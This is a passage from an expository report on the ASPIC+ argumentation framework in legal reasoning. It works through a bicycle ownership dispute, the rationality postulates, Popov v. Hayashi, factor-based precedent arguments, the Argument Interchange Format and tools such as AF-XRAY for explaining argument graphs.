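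The preferred rule gives a different result. A preferred extension is as large as possible, so it includes one of the two prices. One extension contains P20, B20 and U20, and the other contains P25, B25 and U25. U20 defeats John's argument in the first and U25 defeats it in the second, so both extensions contain M. John's argument can't be in any admissible set, because the set would have to defeat both undercutters. Only the rival prices defeat U20 and U25, and no admissible set can contain both prices because they conflict.

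If John's opponent concedes that he paid €25, one way to record this is to move that price from the ordinary premises to the axioms. P20 can then no longer attack P25, so nothing defeats P25, B25 or U25, and all three enter the grounded extension at once. U25 defeats J, so the extension now defends M. Mary is the owner under the grounded rule, and the only preferred extension is the same set. If the €25 had instead come from a receipt that a judge found more reliable than the other side's memory, ranking P25 above P20 would give the same result.

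| State of the dispute | Grounded rule | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price disputed, €20 or €25 | Ownership undecided | Two extensions, Mary is the owner in both |
| €25 conceded | Mary is the owner | One extension, Mary is the owner |
| No evidence of a low price | Ownership undecided | Two extensions, one for each owner |

The concession would protect M even if the law favoured buyers. If the law ranked r2 above r1, M would no longer defeat J, but U25 would still undercut J.

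In the first row, two programs could read the same graph without making a mistake and report different answers. Under the preferred rule, John bought in bad faith whichever price is right. Bad faith is therefore a skeptically justified conclusion, even though no single argument for it belongs to both extensions. Researchers call this a floating conclusion. The grounded rule does not count this kind of agreement, because each argument for bad faith depends on a premise under attack.

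Reasoning by cases can give the wrong result if the list of cases is incomplete. The two prices conflict, but both could be false. If John paid €150, the preferred rule would still yield bad faith, because that price isn't in the graph and every preferred extension includes one of the two prices that are. But the grounded rule seems too cautious if the parties agree that the price was no more than €25. If a modeler entered that upper limit as an axiom, with a rule from it to bad faith, the grounded result would favor Mary without settling the exact price.

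So an auditor needs to know which acceptance rule a system uses, and why. According to the history by Bench-Capon and colleagues, Prakken's 2005 framework for persuasion dialogues uses the grounded rule, while Verheij's logic DefLog generalizes the stable rule, which requires an extension to defeat every argument outside it. A court has to decide who gets the bicycle, so a system that uses the grounded rule needs something more, such as a burden of proof, to turn "undecided" into a judgment.

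Bench-Capon and colleagues formalize the same bicycle dialogue in DefLog, with the concession built in, so that the €25 attacks the €20 and not the reverse. They also find for Mary. But repeating the calculation is enough to reveal an apparent error in their list of defeated sentences. The list includes the sentence that bad faith disables the link from buying to owning, although nothing in their theory attacks that sentence. It should include the link itself instead.

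### Where Toulmin's parts go

Most of Toulmin's layout has a place in ASPIC+, though for half of it the fit is loose.

| Toulmin's part | Nearest part of ASPIC+ | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Conclusion of an argument | Well; the conclusion can also feed a further argument |
| Data | Axioms, ordinary premises or conclusions of subarguments | Well, but the designer must decide which data are open to attack |
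| Warrant | Usually a defeasible rule | Well, though a rule is not itself a premise that someone can undermine |
| Backing | None required | Loosely; the designer has to add statements about the rule's source |
| Qualifier | The choice of a defeasible rule over a strict one | Loosely; "probably" and "presumably" become the same arrow |
| Rebuttal | Usually an undercutting attack | Loosely; an exception that contradicts the claim becomes a rebutting attack |

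The lack of backing is the most serious gap for legal work. In the bicycle theory, r2 has no stated source, and ASPIC+ would compute the same result if a language model had invented the rule. A designer can repair this in two ways, neither of which is standard in ASPIC+. The first is to add the source to the rule's conditions, so that r2 becomes "John is the buyer, and this provision is in force ⇒ John is the owner". An opponent can then undermine the claim that the provision is in force. The second is to make "buyers become owners" a statement in the language, supported by its own argument from a statute, and to use a general defeasible rule to apply such statements to particular cases. This lets an opponent attack the warrant itself.

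Bench-Capon and colleagues connect Toulmin's qualifier with rebutting attacks, since a warrant that holds only "presumably" allows an argument to the contrary. A preference ordering captures some of what the qualifier expressed, but it only compares arguments. It can rank Mary's argument above John's without indicating whether either would satisfy a criminal court.

The designer has to choose what Toulmin's rebuttal attacks, and the choice affects whether preferences matter. If the designer uses the fact that Harry's parents were aliens to undercut the rule about people born in Bermuda, the attack succeeds regardless of preferences. If the designer uses his naturalization to rebut the claim that he is British, the attack fails when the argument for that claim is stronger.

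Wilkinson's reply that the police timed a different car had no place in the original layout, but in ASPIC+ it becomes an undermining attack. Each of Walton's schemes can also be a defeasible rule, and its critical questions point to possible undermining, rebutting or undercutting attacks.

### What keeps the accepted conclusions consistent

A program that accepted "Mary is the owner" and "Mary is not the owner" together would be useless. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed a set of tests, known as rationality postulates, that frameworks of this kind should pass. Every extension should satisfy four of them:

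- Subargument closure: whoever accepts an argument accepts all its subarguments.
- Strict closure: the accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- Direct consistency: no two accepted conclusions conflict.
- Indirect consistency: no conflict appears when strict rules are applied to the accepted conclusions.

Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ passes all four under the grounded, preferred and stable rules if the designer meets certain conditions. The axioms must remain consistent when the strict rules are applied to them. No one-way contrary may target an axiom or the conclusion of a strict rule. The strict rules must also be closed under transposition or a similar property, contraposition. Closure under transposition means that if "p → q" is a rule, then "not q → not p" is a rule too.

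The preference ordering must also be "reasonable". Arguments with no fallible parts must outrank all others, and adding only strict steps and axioms to an argument must not make it stronger or weaker. The ordering must also avoid certain circular rankings. If each member of a group of arguments is left out in turn and the rest are combined by strict steps, at least one combination must not be weaker than the member it leaves out. The last-link and weakest-link principles both give reasonable orderings, under either the elitist or the democratic comparison.

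The bicycle theory passes easily because it has no strict rules. But suppose the designer had written the strict rule "if Mary is the owner, John is not" instead of declaring the two ownership claims contradictory. Suppose also that the law ranks r2 above r1 and that bad faith is not an issue. Mary's argument now extends to "John is not the owner", which attacks John's argument but is too weak to defeat it. John's argument cannot attack Mary's, because no rule leads from his ownership to a denial of hers. All the arguments therefore survive, and the program accepts both that John is the owner and that he is not.

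Transposition adds the missing rule that if John is the owner, Mary is not. John's argument can then defeat Mary's, and the inconsistency disappears. An auditor who reads the nodes one at a time could easily miss a fault like this, because each rule in the faulty version is sensible. However, software can check mechanically whether the strict rules are closed under transposition.

Later researchers added two postulates, non-interference and crash-resistance, which require that unrelated disputes do not affect each other. Unrelated disputes can affect each other if the strict rules include all of classical logic, where a contradiction entails everything. If one knowledge base covers both the bicycle and Lisa's speeding fine, two conflicting arguments about the bicycle combine into an argument that Lisa owes nothing. If the grounded rule can't settle who owns the bicycle, it may then be unable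 to settle the fine either. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) cites a proof that ASPIC+ satisfies non-interference when the preferences rank everything and there are no undercutting attacks. The bicycle case depends on an undercutting attack, which the second condition would exclude.

### The dispute over restricted rebuttal

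ASPIC+ uses restricted rebuttal, which means that nobody can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule, even if the argument used defeasible rules to get there. Modgil and Prakken base their defense of this restriction on the meaning of deduction. They argue that if the premises of a strict step guarantee its conclusion, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and should attack that premise.

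In *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut*, Caminada, Modgil and Oren show why ASPIC+'s limit on rebuttal can be awkward. One speaker says that Bob will attend two conferences, A and I, because both have accepted his papers. A colleague replies that he can't, since his £1000 budget covers only one foreign trip. The speaker reached "Bob will attend both" by a strict step from "Bob will attend A" and "Bob will attend I", so in ASPIC+ the colleague's reply doesn't attack it. To attack the argument, she would have to say that Bob will attend I and therefore not A, or that he will attend A and therefore not I, but she doesn't know which is true.

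The same thing happens in court when a lawyer can show that two witnesses can't both be right but can't show which one is wrong. ASPIC+ still reaches a sensible set of outcomes, because transposition automatically builds both of the more specific arguments. But a graph that displayed them as the lawyer's arguments would attribute to her two positions she never took. Caminada and colleagues grant that restricted rebuttal seems acceptable when a program merely computes results from a fixed set of rules and premises, but they object to it in dialogue, where speakers are committed to what they say.

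Unrestricted rebuttal lets an argument attack any conclusion whose derivation uses a defeasible rule. It would let the colleague's argument stand as she made it, but under the preferred rule it can accept inconsistent conclusions. If all the arguments are equally strong, one preferred extension contains "Bob will attend A", "Bob will attend I" and "Bob will not attend both". Each can defend itself because it attacks the arguments against it. The grounded rule accepts none of the three, which avoids the inconsistency but is uninformative. Caminada and colleagues therefore prove the postulates for their system, ASPIC-, only under the grounded rule, and only where the preferences rank every pair of defeasible rules.

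Repairing the preferred rule has taken years. *Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal* (Cramer and Bhadra, 2020) tracks which arguments jointly support another by a strict rule, and offers a proof of closure and consistency without preferences. Cramer and Friese report an error in that proof, which overlooked strict rules with no conditions. Their system adds preferences and a broader form of rebuttal that can target several subarguments at once. When an attack defeats the conclusion of a strict step, the system can also reject the arguments that supported it. In Bob's case, it could no longer accept each conference separately while rejecting the pair. Cramer and Friese prove all five postulates they consider (strict closure, the two kinds of consistency, non-interference and crash-resistance) under a version of the preferred rule, with undercutting attacks allowed.

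"Based on ASPIC" is too vague a description for someone auditing a legal graph, because the variants differ in which attacks they allow, and guarantees that hold for one may fail for another.

### A framework with no law in it

Modgil and Prakken stress that ASPIC+ is "not a system but a framework for specifying systems". The user supplies the language, rules, axioms, ordering and acceptance rule. The framework therefore allows a designer to include a wrong rule, such as "John stole the bicycle ⇒ John is the owner", and still correctly prove that the resulting extension is consistent.

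ASPIC+ leaves its users considerable freedom, as a recent application outside law shows. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) use ASPIC+ to decide whether a household robot or assistant may do something that affects several people. The test in their ethical theory is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the action. They therefore generally build each argument from one person's moral reason, ignore how many people share it, and use the grounded rule. They recommend making the non-moral facts axioms, so that people can contest only the moral reasons. That may suit a household robot, but in court it would prevent the parties from disputing the facts.

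Whether a statement is derived or assumed can change which arguments survive. Li, Oren and Parsons (2016) conclude in *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* that reasoning in ASPIC+ is not cumulative, meaning it fails at least one of a standard set of conditions for well-behaved defeasible logics. One of those conditions is that adding a conclusion already reached to the premises should not overturn other conclusions.

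The photograph example violates this condition. Under the elitist weakest-link principle, with bad faith left aside, John's argument defeats Mary's because the photograph is weak evidence. But nobody contests that the photograph shows Mary as the original owner, so the program accepts that statement along with John's ownership. If a clerk then enters "Mary was the original owner" as an axiom, the photograph rule is no longer part of the comparison. Mary's argument now relies only on r1, which outranks r2, so the program accepts that she owns the bicycle.

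## How are real court cases put into ASPIC+?

Before ASPIC+ can compute anything about a real case, an analyst has to turn the court's judgment into premises and rules. Judges write for readers who already know the law, so they leave out steps and rarely label a sentence as a fact, a rule or an exception. A real case over a baseball needed more than forty rules, compared with five one-line rules for the bicycle dispute.

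### A baseball with two claimants

In 2001 Barry Bonds hit his record 73rd home run of the season into the stands. A spectator named Popov stopped the ball with his glove, but a crowd attacked him and he lost it before anyone could tell whether he would have held on. Another spectator, Hayashi, who had taken no part in the attack, picked it up. Popov sued him for conversion, the legal wrong of withholding someone else's property. Judge McCarthy ordered the two men to share the ball's value equally.

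Prakken (2012) rebuilt the judge's reasoning in *Reconstructing Popov v. Hayashi in a framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, using the version of ASPIC+ that he had published in 2010. He wrote the legal rules as statements that the parties can argue about, and used two general rules to apply them:

- The rule validity scheme, which is strict, leads from "rule r is valid" to the content of r, a conditional of the form "if φ, then normally ψ".
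- Defeasible modus ponens leads from that conditional and φ to ψ. An argument that r is not applicable undercuts this step.

An opponent can therefore argue that a rule isn't law, or that it is law but has an exception in this case. This is one of the two ways to restore Toulmin's backing to ASPIC+. In the baseball model, a rule is valid if a court used it in a precedent, a legal expert proposed it or the relevant practice follows it. For example, the rule that a ball hit into the stands is abandoned property rests on the long-standing expectations of baseball fans. For most rules without a stated source, Prakken entered validity as an assumption, a type of premise that preferences cannot protect from attack.

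Popov relied on a rule from an earlier case, that someone who possesses a thing, or has a right to possess it, can demand it back from whoever holds it. The judge therefore had to decide whether Popov had ever possessed the ball. He considered two definitions of possession. Professor Gray's requires a fan to have complete control of the ball once both have stopped moving. A looser one, from Professors Bernhardt and Finkelman, requires only active and able efforts to gain control. The looser definition comes from cases about hunting, fishing and salvage, where full control may be impossible. The judge held that it doesn't apply where full control is possible, as it is in a ballpark. In the graph, this holding undercuts the looser definition.

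The judge then asked whether Popov would have kept the ball if nobody had attacked him. Popov testified that he had full control, but the judge found this inconsistent and unconvincing, which undercuts the inference from his testimony to his control of the ball. The ball had also been in his glove, but Prakken's graph includes an argument against the general rule that a ball stopped in a glove would have stayed there, because Popov was still moving and lost contact with the ball during the attack. Popov had therefore failed to prove possession.

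The court was sitting in equity, so the judge could adopt rules that promote "fundamental fairness". He held that Popov had a qualified right to the ball, and therefore a legitimate claim, because Popov had taken significant steps toward possessing abandoned property before others unlawfully interrupted him. Hayashi also had a legitimate claim, because he had picked up the ball and done nothing wrong. In the model, a rule that gives everything to one of two people with legitimate claims is unfair, and an unfair rule is not valid in a case like this.

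The judge took the rule for equal division from the legal scholar Helmholz and two precedents. In those sources, the rule applied to disputes between people who find lost property and the owners of the land where they find it. Prakken therefore added a scheme that extends a valid rule to a relevantly similar type of case. The judge didn't explain why the two types are similar, so Prakken takes the similarity as given.

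Prakken declared three conclusions incompatible: Hayashi must return the ball, Hayashi may keep it, and Popov and Hayashi must share its value. Four arguments conflict with the order to share.

| Rival conclusion | Reason for it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hayashi must return the ball | Popov possessed it | Popov's testimony is not credible, and the catch doesn't show that he would have kept the ball |
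| Hayashi must return the ball | Popov's qualified right is enough | That rule is unfair to Hayashi, so it is not valid |
| Hayashi may keep the ball | He picked up abandoned property | The ball was not loose, because Popov had a qualified right and lost control involuntarily |
| Hayashi may keep the ball | His legitimate claim is enough | That rule is unfair to Popov, so it is not valid |

The order to share and each of its rivals rebut each other. The order is accepted because every rival is also defeated by the arguments in the last column, which are themselves accepted. The model needs no preferences, and grounded and preferred semantics give the same result. The judge still decides the case by a sense of fairness, but uses it to test which rules are valid.

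### Arguing from a precedent

The baseball judge used precedents mainly as sources of rules. Lawyers also compare a new case with an old one, point by point. HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, modeled this as three moves: one side cites a precedent, the other points out a difference or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies. Its successor CATO, by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, describes each case by its factors, typical fact patterns that each favor one side. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues turned CATO's moves into defeasible rules in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (2013; journal issue 2015).

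In the example case, Tony Mason, a bartender, invented a cocktail made with Jack Daniel's whiskey and told a sales representative the recipe. He said he had been promised that his band would appear in the promotion. About a year later the distillery was planning a national campaign for the drink, and Mason sued over his trade secret. He could cite the case of Bryce, a software company that had shown its design method to a possible customer. The customer then produced a manual that duplicated the method's procedures and forms, and Bryce won.

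| Factor | Favors | Mason | Bryce |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| F4: the defendant agreed not to disclose it | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F6: the plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| F15: the product was unique | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| F16: others could reverse-engineer the information | Defendant | Yes | No |
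| F18: the two sides' products were identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F21: the defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |

Mason's and Bryce's cases share two factors for the plaintiff, F6 and F21, and one for the defendant, F1. Because Bryce won, the first step of Mason's argument concludes that {F6, F21} outweighs {F1}. The second step applies this preference to Mason's case and concludes that he should win.

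The distillery can distinguish the precedent at either step. It can undercut the first step by arguing that Bryce may have won because of the nondisclosure agreement or the identical products, neither of which is present in Mason's case. It can undercut the second by pointing out that others could reverse-engineer Mason's recipe, a weakness Bryce's case didn't have. No preference can block these attacks, so Mason has to answer each one with another factor.

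CATO groups factors under more abstract ones, and this grouping determines which replies are available. If two factors in the same group favor opposite sides, one can cancel the other, so the uniqueness of Mason's drink cancels the ease of copying it. If they favor the same side, one can substitute for the other, so Mason's security measures substitute for the missing agreement. But Mason has no factor that can substitute for the identical products, so that attack succeeds and his argument from Bryce fails.

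The reply about security measures is weaker than it looks in the graph. Bryce had both security measures and an agreement, so Mason's security measures only match Bryce's. The scheme lets Mason count them twice, once as a similarity and again as a substitute for the agreement he lacks.

*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) adapts these moves to one legal issue at a time. It groups factors by issue, and identical products bear only on whether the defendant used the information, so their absence wouldn't weaken Mason's argument that he and the distillery had a confidential relationship. The paper mentions a closer precedent on that issue, National Instrument Labs v. Hycel, in which the plaintiff had disclosed information in negotiations but the defendant knew it was confidential. Mason's case has both factors. But none of his factors bears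 on whether the distillery used his recipe, so a lawyer looking at a graph organized this way would know to ask for evidence of use next.

### Ranking legal principles

*An Argumentation-Based Legal Reasoning Approach for DL-Ontology* (Yu and Lu, 2022) presents L-ASPIC, in which the designer explicitly ranks legal principles. Each legal norm is a defeasible rule tied to one principle. To compare two arguments, L-ASPIC applies the democratic version of last-link to the principles behind their last norms instead of the norms themselves.

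The example is a design problem, not a court case. An automated car hits someone, and the only person on board is a drunk passenger, whom the design treats as the driver. One norm is that an intoxicated person should not leave the car. It rests on the principle that AI products should avoid extra risk to their users. Two other norms require whoever caused the accident to move the injured person to safety and give emergency aid, neither of which is possible without leaving the car. These norms rest on the principle that protecting human life is a priority.

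The passenger should get out and help if the principle about human life ranks above the one about users' safety, and stay inside if the ranking is reversed. Three other conclusions hold under both rankings: the passenger loses a driving license, bears criminal responsibility and faces a heavier punishment. Yu and Lu include the ranking in their formal definition of an explanation, so a reader can see that the disputed conclusion depends on it.

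A single ranking simplifies the law considerably. Many norms serve more than one principle, but L-ASPIC records only the primary one. Yu and Lu also acknowledge that rules protecting life defeat rules protecting money "in many, but not all contexts", but their ordering of principles does not account for context.

*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) also derives preferences from principles, but drops undercutting attacks. It argues that someone who claims a norm is inapplicable must give reasons, and that there seems to be no legal basis for letting such attacks succeed regardless of preferences. ASPIC+ already meets the first point, because every undercutting attack is the conclusion of an argument. The second is a real disagreement about exceptions, and accepting the paper's view would mean rebuilding the baseball model, where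 undercutting attacks defeat both Popov's testimony and Hayashi's claim to have picked up a loose ball.

### What people decided before the program ran

In all three models, the calculation came after many human decisions.

| Model | Facts and factors | Rules | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov v. Hayashi | What the judge found, and what he only found unproved | The wording of each rule, including ten commonsense rules, and which rules are exceptions | No ranking, but fairness is a condition of a rule's validity |
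| Arguing from precedent | Which factors each case has, and which side each factor favors | How to group the factors, which determines the possible replies | Drawn from precedents, but someone chose which precedents to enter |
| L-ASPIC | That the drunk passenger counts as the driver | How to translate traffic law, and which rules are strict | One principle for each norm, and the ranking of principles |

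Some of these choices look minor but can change the outcome. The judge wrote that Popov "did not achieve full possession". Prakken read this as meaning that Popov hadn't proved possession, which fits the burden of proof. If an analyst instead entered "Popov did not have possession" as a fact, Hayashi would gain a new argument for keeping the ball, one that doesn't depend on his having picked up a loose ball. Under the second half of the rule about returning property, a holder may keep a thing if the person demanding it has neither possession nor a right to possession, and in the model a qualified right is not a right to possession. The model would then need something more, such as a preference between rules, to reach equal division.

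The wording of a rule can also create a conflict between arguments. Yu and Lu express drivers' duty to be sober as "if x is a driver, then x is sober", so their program builds an argument that the drunk passenger is sober. The program rejects this argument only because the passenger's intoxication is a premise, and in L-ASPIC a bare premise outranks an argument based on a norm. Writing the rule as "drivers ought to be sober" would have avoided the conflict, but this requires a language that distinguishes duties from facts.

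An analyst who represents a case with factors may decide its outcome before any argument begins. In Pierson v. Post, Post was chasing a fox and had cornered it when Pierson killed it. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues point out that an analyst who enters the factor "not caught" leaves Post with nothing to argue, because his whole case was that such a close pursuit should count as catching the fox. Deciding whether Mason took "security measures" also requires judging how much security is reasonable. In *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore let a factor be the conclusion of a further argument.

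Analysts can also disagree about which side a type of fact favors. Bench-Capon and colleagues report that Ashley treated competitive advantage as generally favoring plaintiffs in trade-secrets cases. Critics replied that courts rarely, if ever, cite it as a reason for the plaintiff, but several precedents treat its absence as a reason for the defendant.

Experts can make mistakes when they write so many formulas by hand. In the 2013 manuscript of the precedent model, an axiom that is supposed to list all of Mason's factors includes F1 twice and omits F16. Anyone who copied it as written would remove the distillery's point about reverse engineering, and nobody could challenge the mistake within the graph because axioms can't be attacked.

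### The cost of modeling by hand

Encoding a whole body of law takes far more work than encoding one judgment. Westhofen and colleagues describe a German project in which researchers, a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company tried to formalize 111 traffic rules for highway driving, using a different logic from ASPIC+ (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). The team needed more than 600 terms and could fully formalize only 62 percent of the rules.

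One of the rules requires drivers to "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The lawyers had to define "enough distance", which depends on speed, reaction time, road surface, tires and weather. They also had to specify when "generally" allows an exception. Nobody could list every exception, so the team wrote two versions of the rule, one to detect clear compliance and one to detect clear violations. Cases in between still require a person's judgment.

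Legally trained people encode the same provision differently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, ran a two-week experiment with Australian copyright law. According to a paper in the workshop proceedings, the coders' rules varied very widely, but much less when the coders shared naming conventions and a method. Only some of that variation is notation. Huggins, Witt and Burdon describe two coders who independently encoded the exception for research or study and took different approaches.

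Comparing an encoding with human opinion doesn't always settle which is right. The same paper tests a formalization of Queensland's overtaking rules on 40 maneuvers. Drivers and experts agreed with the program's classification of maneuvers as legal or illegal 84 percent of the time in clear cases, but only 59 percent in borderline ones. Courts are more likely to see borderline cases, where an analyst has no agreed answer to check the model against.

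Popov v. Hayashi has been modeled as an argument graph at least twice. In 2007 Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson used social values, including public order and fairness, to resolve conflicts between arguments. Prakken's later model leaves out public order because he could not easily find it in the judge's statements. He also built arguments with several steps, whereas the earlier model made each applied rule a separate argument. An auditor would therefore see different nodes, different attacks and a different account of what the case was about, even if neither model contains a mistake.

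### Can a reconstruction fit any outcome?

Prakken knew the judge's order when he built his model. He assumed that the judge's reasoning was largely sound and filled its gaps, because he wanted to test the framework rather than the judgment. A skeptic could object that an analyst with this much freedom could have justified any order the judge made.

The baseball model gives the skeptic some support. One of its rules says that the looser definition of possession doesn't apply where full control is possible. If the analyst deleted that rule, Popov would have possession under the looser definition, because he intended to take the ball and stopped its forward motion. He could then demand the ball back. In Prakken's rules, his possession would also cancel Hayashi's legitimate claim, which the order to share depends on, so Popov would get the whole ball. The judgment gives no explicit authority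 for the deleted rule, so an analyst who wanted this outcome could have left it out without contradicting any precedent in the model.

But anyone who disputes the order can use the same experiment. The graph shows that the order depends on the judge's limit on the looser definition and that this limit has no stated source, though it can't prove that the judge was right to impose it. Popov's lawyers would know to challenge the limit on appeal. In a prose judgment, readers could easily take it for background.

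Prakken also shows how the outcome would change if a psychic could tell what would have happened without the attack. If Popov would have kept the ball, he wins outright. If he would have dropped it, Hayashi wins, but only with an extra commonsense rule that Popov's steps toward possession were then not significant. The judge divided the ball's value between them because neither man could prove what would have happened.

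The cocktail case is a better test of the objection, because the first version of the model did not fit the verdict. The jury found for Mason, though it awarded him only a dollar, but his argument from Bryce fails in the graph. The two results are compatible, since Mason could have won on other grounds. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues still suggested two ways to rescue the argument. Perhaps the products were identical in Mason's case too, and CATO's analysts thought this too obvious to record, or perhaps the factor is too weak to distinguish the cases. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they came after the verdict, so an auditor would want to know which factors an analyst entered before learning the outcome and which ones changed afterward.

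A stricter test would be to fix the rules and factors first, then apply them to cases whose outcomes the analyst doesn't know. Prakken grants that generalizing from his study would strictly require an experiment with a substantial number of cases.

Even a reconstruction that passed such a test would show only the model's premises, which may differ from the judge's. A lawyer who relied on the 2007 graph might prepare an appeal about how the court weighed public order, even though Prakken could not easily find that value in the judgment.

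## What can a user learn by inspecting a single node?

Someone who lost a case will probably open the node for the conclusion that went against them and work outward, since few people will read a whole argument graph. Suppose a program uses the grounded rule, and both sides in the bicycle case have agreed that John paid €25. His lawyer then opens the node "John is the owner". A well-designed tool would let her look up five things.

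| What she looks up | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Source text | None for the conclusion itself, which follows from "John is the buyer" and a rule with no statute attached |
| Type | The conclusion of a defeasible rule |
| Status | Rejected |
| Attackers and defenders | Mary's claim rebuts it and John's bad faith undercuts it; no argument defends it against the charge of bad faith |
| Change that would reverse the status | Two changes together: evidence that €25 was a fair price, and a law that ranks good-faith buyers above original owners |

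The last row requires some reasoning. Deleting the €25 price from the graph wouldn't help John, because the €20 price would then have no attacker and would support bad faith just as well. Evidence that €25 was a fair price for this bicycle would undercut the step from the price to bad faith. But that would only make John's claim undecided, because Mary's equally strong claim would still attack it. To win, he would also need the law to favor buyers like him.

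Rotolo and Sartor define a contrastive explanation as one that identifies a minimal set of facts or norms whose presence or removal would block a conclusion. For the conclusion "Mary is the owner", the fair price is such a fact, because adding it leaves her claim undecided too.

### Why an inference needs its own node

John's lawyer can challenge the step from buying to owning only if she can select it. For this reason, the Argument Interchange Format (AIF), a shared format for storing argument graphs and moving them between programs, makes every step a node. Rahwan and Reed (2009) explain in *The Argument Interchange Format* that earlier argument notations were each tied to a particular tool. AIF's designers wanted a common language that could connect formal frameworks such as ASPIC+ with diagramming software.

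*The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) Specification* (2011), by the Argumentation Research Group at the University of Dundee, defines four kinds of node:

- Information nodes hold statements, such as "John is the buyer".
- Inference nodes record the use of a rule to get from premises to a conclusion.
- Conflict nodes record that one element counts against another.
- Preference nodes record that one element outranks another.

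No link may run directly between two information nodes. Anyone who connects two statements has to specify whether the connection is an inference, a conflict or a preference. In AIF, part of the bicycle graph looks like this:

- John is the buyer → inference (buyers become owners) → John is the owner
- John bought in bad faith → conflict → inference (buyers become owners)

The objection about bad faith is linked to the inference node, so a user who opens that node will find it. If the inference were only an arrow, there would be no node to link the objection to.

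In the specification's example of an argument from expert opinion, Dr. Phil is an expert in psychology and says that tipping lowers self-esteem, so the argument concludes that it does. A conflict node links the objection that Dr. Phil is unreliable to the inference, which leaves open whether tipping lowers self-esteem. Each conflict node works in only one direction, so Mary's and John's rival claims to the bicycle would need two.

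A user can open and question preference nodes in the same way. A preference can be the conclusion of an inference, so someone who sees one argument ranked above another can look for the reasons behind the ranking.

Rahwan and Reed also describe ArgDF, a prototype that stores the assumptions behind each argument scheme. In their example, Allen, a sports expert, says that Brazil has the best football team. A user who inspects this argument can see its unstated assumptions and object that Allen is biased, even though the argument never mentioned bias. Walton's critical questions thus become points in the graph that a user can attack.

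AIF records arguments but has no rule for accepting them. A program has to translate the graph into a framework such as ASPIC+ to determine whether John's claim is accepted.

### Tracing a status back to its reasons

A user who doubts an argument's status can check it by playing out a debate. *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (2014) describes a game in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent. The opponent must try every possible counterargument to the proponent's last move. Each counterargument opens a new branch of the debate, and the proponent has to win every branch.

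If John's lawyer is the proponent of John's claim to ownership, the opponent replies that John bought in bad faith. The graph contains no answer to that, so John's lawyer loses that branch and the game. If Mary's lawyer is the proponent of Mary's claim, the opponent's only move is John's claim to ownership. Mary's lawyer replies that John bought in bad faith, the opponent has no answer, and Mary's claim stands.

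*The Skeptic's Argumentation Game* (Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, 2024) states the same idea as a single rule: an argument is defeated if it is attacked by an argument that is not defeated. A program can apply this rule repeatedly, starting from the arguments that nothing attacks. While the parties still dispute the price, the rule cannot decide between the two prices, because each is defeated only if the other is not. Everything that depends on the price therefore stays undecided.

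### Finding the attack that would settle an undecided argument

A user who opens an undecided node needs to know what keeps it undecided. *AF-XRAY* (Xia, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for finding this in graphs where every node is a whole argument and every link is an attack.

AF-XRAY arranges the arguments in layers. Those with no attackers go at the bottom, the arguments they defeat go in the next layer, and so on upward. In the bicycle dispute with the price agreed, the argument from bad faith would be in the bottom layer, John's claim in the next, and Mary's claim above his. An argument's status depends only on the layers below it. Undecided arguments can't be settled this way, so AF-XRAY displays them outside the layers.

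The program also de-emphasizes attacks that a minimal explanation can omit. For example, Mary's claim successfully attacks John's, but the explanation doesn't need this attack because bad faith has already defeated his claim at a lower layer.

For undecided arguments, AF-XRAY searches for "critical attacks", which are minimal sets of attacks whose temporary removal gives every argument in the graph a definite status under the grounded rule. Xia and colleagues demonstrate this on a graph of wild-animal cases, with 26 arguments and 33 attacks, from Bench-Capon's *Representation of Case Law as an Argumentation Framework* (2002).

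The fox case is Pierson v. Post, whose judges disagreed about how close a hunter must come to catching an animal to possess it. Judge Tompkins argued for the court that mere pursuit falls short, while Judge Livingston argued in dissent that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded rule leaves both undecided, along with three other arguments. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* notes that cycles like this one can help a court find the source of a disagreement.

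AF-XRAY finds two ways to settle all five arguments. If the user suspends Livingston's attack on Tompkins, Tompkins's argument is accepted and Livingston's is rejected, and suspending Tompkins's attack on Livingston reverses the result. The program can't determine which attack to suspend. The user would be choosing between Tompkins's aim of having a clear rule and Livingston's aim of encouraging people to kill foxes.

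Suspending either attack in the full graph does not settle who gets the fox. The only attack on "the pursuer had a right to the animal" is the argument that he was not in possession. A whaling custom, a rule about branding and a rule about escaped domesticated animals already defeat that argument in the full graph, though none of them applies to a hunted fox. Bench-Capon removes the arguments that don't fit the facts before evaluating the rest. The choice between Tompkins and Livingston then decides the case. Pierson keeps the fox under Tompkins's argument, and Post has a right to it under Livingston's.

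When the price of the bicycle is in dispute, the arguments for the two prices attack each other. Suspending either attack settles every argument, and in both cases Mary is the owner, as she was under the preferred rule.

### The Article 6 tools

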